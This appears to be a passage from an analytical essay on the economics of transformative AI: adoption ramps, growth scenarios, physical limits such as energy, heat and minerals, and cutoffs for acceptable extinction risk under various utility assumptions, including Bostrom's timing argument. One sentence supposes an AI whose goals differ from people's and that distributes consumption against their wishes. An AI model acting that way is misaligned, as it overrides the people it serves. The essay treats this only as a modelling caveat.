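Neither Jones's model nor Growiec and Prettner's has a ramp-up. Growiec and Prettner mention that adopting AI may bring a long period of stagnant productivity, but their calculation starts when AI takes over, with consumption at today's level and growth already at its full new rate. This makes growth rates easy to compare, but it leaves out the years before the takeover and any delay after it.

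An S-shaped adoption curve starts slowly, is steepest when half of firms have adopted the technology and then flattens. A common version is

share of firms using AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year when half of firms have adopted AI, and k sets the speed of adoption. Fitting the curve to the Census figures of 18% at the end of 2025 and 21% about half a year later gives a k of about 0.38. On this curve, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029 and nine tenths by 2035. But two survey results are a weak basis for a forecast. If the second figure were 20%, adoption would not reach half of firms until 2031.

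The curve also assumes that all firms eventually adopt AI, and it counts any use as adoption, so it is far above the OECD projection that 30–60% of firms will use AI regularly in their core business by 2034.

If adoption brings only a one-time gain, its contribution to growth rises and then falls, as in Arnon's projection. If the eventual gain is 7% and k is 0.38, AI would add about 0.65 percentage points to growth when half of firms use it, but only 0.23 when 90% do.

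The next table instead assumes a lasting rise in growth from 2% to 10% and compares ways it could happen. Consumption today is set to 1. In the S-shaped case, half of the rise has happened after ten years.

| Path of growth | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Immediate jump to 10% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Even rise over 20 years | 1.5 | 3.3 | 24.5 |
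| S-shaped rise over 20 years | 1.4 | 3.3 | 24.5 |
| No change for 30 years, then a jump to 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The length of the ramp-up matters far more than its shape. An even rise and an S-shaped rise both delay the gains by ten years on average, so from year 20 onwards consumption is 55% lower than it would be after an immediate jump. If the gains came only after a 30-year wait, as with electricity, consumption after 40 years would be less than a tenth of what it would be after an immediate jump.

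### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In some models, growth rises as machines take over more tasks. Korinek and Suh split work into very small tasks and assume that machines can do 61% of them at the start. They base a five-year and a 20-year scenario on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's statement in May 2023 that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away. Machines' share of tasks rises by about eight percentage points a year in the five-year scenario and about two in the 20-year one.

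| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with some left to people | Eventually limited by slower automation | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

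Wages collapse before full automation because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. With the model's initial stock of capital, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine once machines can do about 82% of tasks. At the faster pace, machines reach that share in just under three years. With the model's inputs, wages end up at about 36% of their starting level, even though output keeps growing.

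In the bout-of-automation scenario, legal or cultural barriers could keep some work for people. Wages fall at first, then recover once the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's later account of the scenarios, points out that wages can therefore fall even if full automation never happens.

Machines that can do every task would not make people rich at once. If full automation came on the first day, output would rise by only 31%, because the economy would have no more machines than before. All further growth would come from building more of them. The long-run rate follows from the model's inputs:

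(output per unit of capital − discount rate − depreciation) / γ = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18%

Growth of 18% requires people to save 56% of output. If they saved 27%, roughly today's global share, growth would be only 3.5%. The 18% figure therefore depends on a large rise in investment as well as full automation.

The scenarios also assume that firms use machines for a task as soon as the technology allows, so the 5 and 20 years cover only the time until machines can do everything. If firms then needed another 10 years to make use of them, the fast scenario would take 15 years instead of 5. If the fast scenario had begun when Hinton made his forecast, wages would have collapsed by about the middle of 2026, which did not happen.

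### Start dates and speeds compared

O'Neill and colleagues turn five published views of AI into yearly paths for world output per person. They took the growth rates from the original works but chose much of the timing themselves. This table, calculated from those rates, shows output per person as a multiple of its level at the end of 2025.

| Scenario | Growth path | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
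| Historical trend | 2.07% a year | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| Modest growth (Acemoglu) | 2.19% from 2026 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Widespread adoption (Goldman Sachs) | 2.74% in 2026–2035, then the trend | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| Baseline AGI (Korinek and Suh) | Even rise from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Intelligence explosion (Aschenbrenner) | 15% in 2027, 30% from 2028 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 132 |
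| Human extinction (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Baseline AGI path until 2030, zero in 2031 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

The intelligence explosion scenario is based on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. O'Neill and colleagues start it in 2028. If the whole acceleration came five years later, output per person in 2045 would be about 39 times its 2025 level instead of 132 times. The early start looks doubtful because growth of 15% in 2027 would require factories, power supplies and businesses around the world to change within months. In the United States, only about a fifth of firms reported using AI in spring 2026.

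The baseline AGI path starts more slowly, but its even rise is also a simplification. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth depends on how quickly the economy builds machines, and it need not rise by the same amount each year. None of the five paths includes an S-shaped ramp-up or an initial dip in productivity.

The start date of the growth gains matters most when extinction could come early. In the human extinction scenario, people in 2030 are only about 8% richer than on the historical trend, and humanity is extinct by 2031.

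## How long very fast growth could last

In the standard case, fast growth continues forever. At high rates, even a few decades of growth produce an enormous economy. The table shows output as a multiple of today's.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 7.4 | 403 | 22,000 |
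| 30% | 2.3 years | 20 | 8,100 | 3.3 million |

Growiec and Prettner, who also assume endless growth, acknowledge that output cannot physically become infinite in finite time. Some physical limits, such as the time it takes to build a factory, restrict how fast output can grow. Others, such as the supply of sunlight, restrict how large the economy can become and therefore how long a surge can last.

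### Energy, heat and land

People use energy at a rate of about 18 trillion watts, or 18 terawatts (TW). That figure comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), part of a series by Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics. The Sun supplies far more. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, use figures for sunlight that imply the Earth absorbs about 123,000 TW, or 6,800 times human energy use. If energy use rises in step with output, growth of 30% a year would close that gap in about 29 years. (If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, it takes 34 years.)

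Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Abbot and Malani calculate when this heat would trigger a runaway greenhouse effect, which would make the planet uninhabitable. Climate models put the threshold at roughly 10–21% more heat than the Earth now absorbs from the Sun. With f for that percentage and log for the natural logarithm, the time left is

years = log(f × absorbed sunlight / today's energy use) / yearly growth of energy use

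They get about 300 years for energy use that grows by 2.3% a year, close to its historical pace. The formula gives 22 to 24 years for growth of 30% a year from 18 TW.

Dangerous warming would come sooner. A simpler equation in the same paper implies 0.6°C of warming once heat from human activity reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, which takes 14 years at 30% growth. Eight years later, that heat reaches 10% of absorbed sunlight and the warming reaches 6°C. The equation leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming.

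Solar panels avoid most of this problem because the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. But they need space. Binder assumes that a panel at a sunny site delivers 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Covering all the land on Earth would supply 6,000 TW, or 330 times today's energy use, and leave no room for farms or forests.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that sunlight on a much smaller area, less than 2% of oceans or deserts, could raise energy use a hundredfold. But the calculation assumes 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and ignores losses in the panels. If panels produced 40 watts per square metre, a hundredfold rise would take about an eighth of the oceans or 30% of all land. Electric machines use only about a third as much energy as the fuel-burning machines they replace, so a tenth of all land might be enough.

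The same paper considers solar farms in space. If they captured 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work, people would have over a billion times as much energy as today. The next table shows how long energy use could grow before it reached each limit.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 10% growth | Years at 20% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 330 | 58 | 29 | 19 |
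| Runaway greenhouse from non-solar energy | 680–1,430 | 65–73 | 33–36 | 22–24 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,800 | 88 | 44 | 29 |
| Solar farms in space | 1 billion | 207 | 104 | 69 |
| The Sun's entire output | 20 trillion | 307 | 153 | 102 |

At 30% growth, a billionfold increase in energy use would let growth continue only 40 years longer than using all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Abbot and Malani point out that the heat limit would not apply to industry in space, though it would still apply to any energy sent back to Earth. People on Earth could therefore benefit only from the information and goods that space industry produced. Space industry would also have to become large within about two decades to keep growth at 30%.

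### Minerals

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a hundredfold rise in energy use, using today's solar power designs, would take 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known and estimated deposits contain about 6.6 billion tonnes. The paper suggests that better technology could extract some of the much larger amount spread thinly through the Earth's crust.

*The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5% copper, while the crust averages only 0.006%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

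Using less copper is more promising. Binder designs thin, light solar panels that last one year, and a 1,000 TW system of them would need 0.9 billion tonnes of copper. Aluminium is far more abundant and could replace copper in most electrical uses, with thicker but lighter cables. The panels would exhaust present reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 TW. Energy use would reach that level in under six years at 30% annual growth. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder expects panels could work without caesium.

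Panels that last a year also suit a growing economy better than a mature one. Once growth stopped, people would have to replace the whole system every year or switch to sturdier panels that need more material.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) guess that minerals will not be the limiting factor, because shortages have never capped economic growth. People responded to them by using resources more efficiently, finding substitutes and improving their mines. This history is less reassuring at 30% growth, because people would have much less time to find substitutes or open new mines. Demand for a metal doubles in 23 years if it grows by 3% a year, but in 2.3 years if it grows by 30%.

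### How quickly factories can multiply

Power stations and advanced factories usually take one to three years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and the economy uses three quarters of its factories to build more. The stock of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 28% a year compounded continuously. Growth near 30% a year therefore does not require faster construction than today's if machines supply all the labour.

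Binder reaches a similar result from US data on what 398 industries buy from each other and how much equipment each one uses. He calculates the fastest rate at which these industries could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work using today's production methods. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, the economy could double in 1.2 years if it reinvested everything and ran its factories as hard as it would in a national emergency. In an illustration where people consume part of the output, it doubles in about 2.2 years, or 32% growth a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* adds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods since 1947, which cut the fastest doubling time to between four and eight months.

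These rates apply to an economy that has already shifted from services and consumer goods to machinery and metals. Binder expects that shift to take several years in the United States, so growth in a surge would at first be slower than the calculated maximum.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as machines multiply, though they describe their work as a rough research note. In their first stage, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. If that took a decade, output would grow 23% a year. Robots then build more robots, and their number doubles in about a year. As production grows, robots get cheaper to make, and the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population. They take an upper limit from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

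A reader objects, in a comment on the online version of *The industrial explosion*, that solar-powered factories could not double that fast because of the energy they need. This is true of today's technology. On Binder's figures, a solar power sector takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, so an economy that depends on it cannot grow faster than 64% a year. But his lightweight panels, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would repay the energy used to make them in about ten days. After including the factories and production delays, he finds that the system could double in about 16 days.

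His design would allow doubling within weeks, but it relies on unproven parts. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries would need to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. He also thinks that robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains than solar panels, might slow growth more than energy does.

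Faster construction does not raise the limits on the size of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is 10 to 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, the surge would last 10 to 13 years. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a thousandfold rise would take less than five and a half years.

People could also choose to stop before they reached a physical limit. Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable, according to Forethought's page for his podcast interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth*. In one of his examples, two equal countries can each grow by 80% a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so while the other reinvests only half, the first has twice the other's productive capacity after two years.

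### More value from the same energy

The energy calculations assume that every unit of output always takes the same amount of energy, but Abbot and Malani find that output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. This matters a lot at ordinary growth rates. If this trend continued, income per person kept growing at its recent 1.7% a year and the population stayed constant, energy use would rise by only about 0.5% a year, and the heat limit would be more than a thousand years away.

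At 30% growth, the same efficiency gains would delay the point at which energy use matches all absorbed sunlight by about one year (from 29 years to 31, after rounding). If efficiency improved ten times as fast, by 12% a year, energy use would reach that point in 49 years. Physics limits these gains in heavy industry. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, so perfect efficiency there would allow output to double only once more without using more energy, which is 2.3 years of growth.

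Output can also become more valuable without using more material. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets a play on one stage entertain far more people than a theatre could hold. Better software, medicine and entertainment could keep raising living standards after heavy industry had stopped expanding. This is a good reason to expect some growth after a surge, but a weaker one to expect 30% growth. If energy use stayed constant at that growth rate, people would have to get 20 times as much value from each unit of energy after ten years, and 8,100 times as much after thirty.

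Economists and natural scientists have argued about limits to growth for decades. The economist Robert Solow wrote that if other inputs could easily replace natural resources, the world could in effect do without them. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* supports his critics Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, who held that production always takes energy and materials from nature. Even recycling uses energy, so growth is limited by how fast nature renews resources. In *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, the physicist Kümmel (2024) bases a similar warning on the laws of thermodynamics, under which every process converts energy and increases disorder.

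Forecasts of imminent collapse have a poor record. Abbot and Malani cite postwar predictions of mass famine before 2000, which underestimated gains in productivity and the fall in birth rates. In their model, waste heat either never stops growth or does so within a few hundred years, depending on assumptions about population and innovation. But their optimism concerns growth of a few percent a year, which leaves time for efficiency and substitution to have a large effect. At 30% a year, the remaining dispute is mostly over whether growth on Earth would last two decades or five.

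### Acceptable risk when the surge ends

The next table shows how the acceptable-risk cutoff in the standard case depends on how long the surge lasts. After the surge, growth returns to 2% a year and people keep their gains.

| Length of surge | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 30% growth, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 30% growth, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3% | 5.1% | 5% | 16% |
| 10 years | 3.5% | 6.1% | 9% | 27% |
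| 20 years | 4.5% | 6.3% | 16% | 40% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 6.3% | 27% | 56% |
| Endless | 4.9% | 6.3% | 36% | 67% |

With γ = 2, most of the benefit of fast growth comes early, because people soon approach the upper limit of utility. Ten years of 30% growth provide 96% of the welfare gain from endless 30% growth, and ten years of 10% growth provide 70% of the gain from endless 10% growth.

With log utility, only discounting makes later growth less valuable, so ten years of fast growth provide 18% of the benefit of endless fast growth. To provide 90%, fast growth would have to last 115 years. Growing at 30% a year for that long would multiply consumption by a million billion, about 50 times what the Sun's entire output could support at today's energy efficiency.

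The 67% cutoff therefore depends on growth that physical production could not sustain. The next table gives the cutoffs for log utility if consumption stops growing when it reaches a fixed ceiling. The same ceiling applies to the world without AI, which takes centuries to reach it.

| Ceiling on consumption (today = 1) | Years to reach it at 10% growth | Cutoff at 10% | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Cutoff at 30% |
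|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 22% | 15 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 69 | 28% | 23 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 92 | 31% | 31 | 46% |
| None | – | 36% | – | 67% |

With γ = 2, none of these ceilings changes the cutoff by more than about 0.1 percentage points. With log utility, a ceiling makes the growth rate matter less, because faster growth only brings people to the same level sooner. The lower end of Davidson and Hadshar's range for energy use is a thousandfold increase. If consumption can rise by that much, raising growth from 10% to 30% increases the cutoff by 11 percentage points, compared with 30 without a ceiling.

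The cutoff also depends on whether people keep their gains. Suppose a surge of 30% growth exhausted some essential resource after ten years, and consumption fell back to where it would have been without AI. The cutoff would drop from 6.1% to 1.6% with γ = 2, and from 27% to 3.4% with log utility.

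## How much of the extra output people consume

Growth models forecast output, but people benefit mainly from the part they consume. Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's model both start consumption at today's level and let it grow at the full AI rate from the first day. This is awkward for Growiec and Prettner's model, in which fast growth comes from accumulating computers and robots. In its equation for the capital stock, anything people consume reduces what they can invest, but the welfare calculation counts the growth and not the consumption people give up to invest.

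### What the investment costs

Suppose a country that saves 20% of its output starts saving 50% to build machines. Consumption first falls from 80% of output to 50%, which is 62.5% of its old level. If output then grows 10% a year, consumption takes almost five years to return to its old level and about six to reach the level it would have had without AI.

In the standard case with γ = 2, this start makes the shortfall from the ceiling on utility 1.6 times as large (1/0.625):

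With AI: 350 − 1.6/0.12 = 350 − 13.3 = 336.7

Cutoff: 1 − 325/336.7 = 3.5%

The sacrifice therefore lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 3.5%. With log utility, the cutoff falls from 36% to 34%. The drop is smaller with γ = 2 and 30% growth, from 6.3% to 5.8%, because faster growth makes up for the early loss sooner. If consumption had to fall to a third of its old level, a planner with γ = 2 would gain nothing from 10% growth.

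Consumption need not fall that far. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation raises output by 31% on the first day, and people then save 56% of total output. If they saved 27% before, consumption would drop to 79% of its old level and recover in about 16 months. Growth from new ideas may not require people to consume less, since better technology can make existing machines more productive. Jones has this kind of growth in mind, so his starting point is easier to defend than Growiec and Prettner's.

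### Why the growth rate depends on γ

How much people are willing to save depends on the curvature of utility. A planner who invests one unit of consumption at a net return of R has 1 + R units a year later. Discounting makes those units worth less. They also lose value because people are richer by then, at a rate of γ times the growth of consumption. Extra saving stops being worthwhile when the return only just makes up for both losses. This is the same rule that links interest rates to expected growth, and solving it for growth gives

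growth of consumption = (return on capital − discount rate) / γ

With a 2% discount rate and log utility, people would choose 30% growth if capital returned 32% a year. With γ = 2, capital would have to return 62%.

The next table shows what people would choose if capital returned 32% after depreciation of 6%. Each dollar of capital then produces 38 cents a year, compared with 22 cents today. The calculation generously assumes that the whole existing capital stock becomes this productive at once, which raises output by about 70%. It also assumes that people save 27% of output today.

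| γ | Growth people choose | Share of output saved | Consumption at the start (today = 1) | Cutoff | Cutoff if consumption grew 30% a year from today's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95% | 0.12 | 63% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 68% | 0.74 | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 15% | 55% | 1.05 | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 42% | 1.36 | 2.2% | 2.3% |

The same machines bring 30% growth to a society with log utility (γ = 1) but only 15% to one with γ = 2, because people who value extra consumption less in the future have less reason to wait for it. An analyst who assumes 30% growth for every γ therefore assumes better machines when γ is higher. The 30% row in Growiec and Prettner's table of cutoffs covers four values of γ, so it compares four technologies as well as four attitudes to risk. At their 3% discount rate, people would choose 30% growth if capital returned 24% with γ = 0.7, 33% with log utility,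 48% with γ = 1.5 and 63% with γ = 2.

The correction lowers the cutoffs by between a twentieth and an eighth, much less than the effect of γ. A more serious problem is that, in the first row of the table, a society with log utility would cut its consumption by 88% for the sake of later growth. It is hard to imagine any population agreeing to that. If log utility describes saving this badly, it may also be a poor guide to how much extinction risk people would accept. A model could avoid the problem by using separate parameters for saving and risk, but neither paper does.

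### Cheap goods and scarce ones

People buy particular things, and AI will make some of them much cheaper than others. Statisticians measure the growth of real consumption by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending, so total growth depends on how spending shifts between products.

Suppose households spend half their money on products that AI makes plentiful, such as software and manufactured goods, and half on housing and personal care, which remain scarce. Supply grows by 18% a year for the plentiful half and 2% for the scarce half. Consumption then grows by 10% in the first year, as in Jones's calculation. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5, growth slows after that because the scarce half takes up a growing share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's growth disease.

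| Consumption per person (today = 1) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Plentiful and scarce goods | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Steady 10% growth | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |

People end up twice as well off as they would have been without AI, however cheap the plentiful goods become. The cutoff falls from 4.9% to 3.0% with γ = 2, and from 36% to 8% with log utility. Robots that build houses would ease the scarcity, but they could not add land where people want to live.

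In this example, if statisticians used today's prices as fixed weights, consumption would appear to rise 3.6-fold in ten years, although people would be only twice as well off. They can avoid this error by updating the weights. A forecaster who extends the first year's 10% growth forever makes a similar mistake.

Free services create an error in the other direction. A free AI tutor adds nothing directly to measured consumption, and can reduce it by replacing a paid tutor. If free AI services were worth as much to people as an immediate 5% rise in consumption, they would justify a risk of 0.4% with γ = 2 and 0.7% with log utility. Those cutoffs are about seven times as high as those for Acemoglu's 0.66% productivity gain.

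The loss from extinction already includes free benefits. Jones explains that a year of life is worth more than a year's consumption because people value most of what they consume at more than its price. What people pay for safety presumably also reflects free pleasures, such as time with their children. A planner who counts today's free benefits in the loss but leaves new ones out of the gain sets the cutoff for acceptable risk too low.

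### Who receives the growth

If output per person grew by 10% a year while pay grew by 2%, labour's share of US output would fall from 53% to 24% after ten years and 5% after thirty. Almost all the extra income would go to people who own shares, land or machines.

When only some people receive the extra consumption that AI brings, average consumption overstates the rise in welfare, because extra consumption adds less utility the more a person already consumes. In the next table, everyone starts with the same consumption and the average grows by 10% a year, but those who receive none of the extra consumption stay on the old path of 2% growth.

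| Share of people who receive the extra consumption | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 36% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 8% |

All three rows have the same average growth. With γ = 2, concentrating the gains among a tenth of the population lowers the cutoff more than reducing growth from 10% to 3% would.

A worker whose consumption never rises above what it would have been without AI has no reason to accept any extinction risk for the sake of growth. Some workers could end up worse off even if AI proves safe, as office and professional workers do in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues.

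Jones observes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, but this holds only if the growth reaches them. People who own nothing but their ability to work would need transfers, such as payments funded by taxes on capital. These would become easy to afford, though whoever controls the machines by then would still have to agree to pay them. After thirty years of 10% annual growth, output per person would be 20 times today's, so distributing a tenth of it equally would give everyone twice today's average output.

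Growiec and Prettner note that a planner might maximise total utility, average utility, or the utility of whoever is worst off. The last kind of planner would place no value on AI-driven growth that bypasses the poorest. Growiec and Prettner leave inequality aversion out of their calculations. They note that this probably understates the harm from an AI whose goals differ from people's, since the AI might also distribute consumption in a way that people reject.

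### Longer lives

AI could also reduce deaths from disease, and in Jones's model this affects the acceptable risk far more than growth does. Halving mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%. The reason is that mortality is part of the effective discount rate, which falls from 2% to 1.5%:

With AI: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458

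Cutoff: 1 − 325/458 = 29%

Longer lives raise the main term from 350 to 466.7, a gain of about 117 years of present-day consumption. Faster growth adds at most 25 years. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are in the same units. In his simpler model, a person's chance of surviving depends only on the sum of the two hazards, so a fall of half a percentage point in yearly mortality offsets an extinction hazard of 0.5% a year.

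Once mortality is halved, faster growth hardly changes the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, halving mortality would justify a risk of 26% if consumption kept growing at 2% a year, 29% if it grew at 10%, and only 30.4% if it became infinite. With 2% growth, cutting mortality by a little under a tenth would justify as much risk as permanent 10% growth alone.

Jones chose the halving of mortality as an illustration, and the growth forecasts don't imply it. AI could speed up software and office work without curing heart disease. New treatments also need trials, and hospitals have to adopt them. If mortality stayed at 1% for 20 years and then halved, the cutoff would be 23% instead of 29%.

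The result becomes extreme when the planner gives the future more weight. Jones considers infinite consumption with an effective discount rate of 0.55% before any change in mortality. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 3.1% if mortality stays the same and 91% if it halves. The risk jumps because halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 0.05%, which makes the future enormously valuable. Part of that value comes from extra people, since the model holds the birth rate constant and lower mortality therefore makes the population grow faster forever.

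To show that endless population growth is not essential, Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. This figure is more believable than 91%, but it still depends on counting a larger population as a benefit.

### Counting benefits in years of life

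Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future people out and asks what would be best for those alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. With x for the probability that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

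(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom also allows life to become better, not just longer. If life with AI were twice as good, the 33% cutoff would rise to 67%. In the standard case, higher consumption alone is unlikely to make life that much better. With γ = 2, it could improve life by at most 17%, because utility has a ceiling. With log utility, consumption would have to rise 400-fold for utility to double. A large improvement would have to come from something else, such as better health.

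Most of the difference between Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 29% comes from discounting and from the assumed length of life. The next table applies Bostrom's approach to both sets of lifespans, with no change in quality of life. The discount rates exclude mortality because the lifespans already account for it.

| Remaining life expectancy | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, rising to 60 | 33% | 24% | 15% |
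| 100 years, rising to 200 (Jones) | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 40 years, rising to 1,400 (Bostrom) | 97% | 69% | 44% |

With Jones's lifespans and a 1% discount rate, the result is close to the 26% that his own model gives for longer lives without faster growth.

The 97% cutoff also comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom often recommends waiting if research can make the AI safer in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting, or 2.6 years at a 3% discount rate. If the risk starts at 50%, the delays are 9.4 and 11.3 years. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers could learn most from testing the actual system.

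The main objection is that extinction also prevents all future lives. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for publishing the analysis for living people while postponing the one that includes later generations. A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the related point that earlier generations, had they reasoned this way, would have staked humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the approach as a complete moral view, but that it is worth working out what one element of a more complex view implies. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the 97% figure is not enough by itself to decide whether to launch.

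Living people may also care about more than how many years they live. Haggstrom expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe to live to 1,000. Many want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel. His argument does not cover the wish for humanity to survive, and the strength of that wish is disputed. One commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad.

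Haggstrom thinks such questions should be settled by consent, with a solid majority of the world's population agreeing before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent would matter even if the average gain were large, because the people who bear the risk are not equally likely to benefit. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving them extra weight would favour moving faster. As with the gains from growth, this argument depends on the treatments reaching them.

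Adding up life-years also ignores who gets them. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. Under his formula, it would then be acceptable to build an AI that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Few people would accept that trade. Death is also the worst possible outcome in the formula. Another commenter objects that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse.

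Progress in ordinary medicine would weaken the case for taking the risk, just as faster ordinary growth does in Jones's model. Bostrom agrees that advances in longevity research would justify a later launch. If medicine without superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to 80, the cutoff at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 28%.

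## When the danger comes before the benefits

The acceptable-risk cutoffs in the standard case are calculated as if the whole extinction risk falls on the day people adopt AI and fast growth starts the same day. In practice, either could come decades before the other. A system might become dangerous as soon as a company trains it, while hospitals and factories still need years to make good use of it.

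The table shows how a gap of 20 years changes the cutoff for AI that raises growth to 10%.

| When the risk falls | When fast growth starts | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Today | 4.9% | 36% |
| Today | In 20 years | 2.3% | 28% |
| In 20 years | In 20 years | 3.2% | 35% |
| In 20 years | Today | 7.1% | 46% |

If people take the risk today but wait 20 years for the growth, discounting reduces the gain by a third. With γ = 2, the gain shrinks by another third because ordinary growth will have made people 49% richer by then, so extra consumption adds less to their welfare. Together, these effects cut the gain from 16.7 years of present-day consumption to 7.5, while extinction would still destroy 325. With log utility, only discounting reduces the gain. If the wait were 30 years, as with electricity, the cutoffs would be 1.5% with γ = 2 and 24% with log utility.

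If the risk also comes in year 20, discounting shrinks the gain and the loss equally, so it no longer affects the cutoff. People are still richer by then, which lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 3.2% with γ = 2 but barely changes it with log utility.

The cutoffs in the last row are higher because people enjoy 20 years of fast growth before they face the danger. But these cutoffs apply only if accepting the growth commits people to the later risk. Suppose people could stop using AI in year 20, avoid the danger and keep their gains. They would be seven times as rich as today, and a planner with γ = 2 would then refuse any risk above 0.65%.

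### Waiting for a safer system

Jones notes that delaying AI until the risk is lower may be best. In the standard case with 10% growth, a planner with γ = 2 would postpone both the risk and the growth by a year if this reduced a 4% risk to 3.88%. A planner with log utility would do so if it reduced a 10% risk to 9.4%. At 30% growth, the 10% risk would have to fall to 8.8%, because a year's delay gives up more growth.

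Whether a year of delay achieves this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company whose computing power doubles every six months. If the company starts developing its next systems a year late, it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. In his scenario, spending the early months entirely on safety and then catching up in this way lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

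The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 8% assumes that safety research is productive enough for the company to meet both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline. The comparison with the standard case is still useful, because a planner there would wait a year for a much smaller fall in risk.

### A new risk every year

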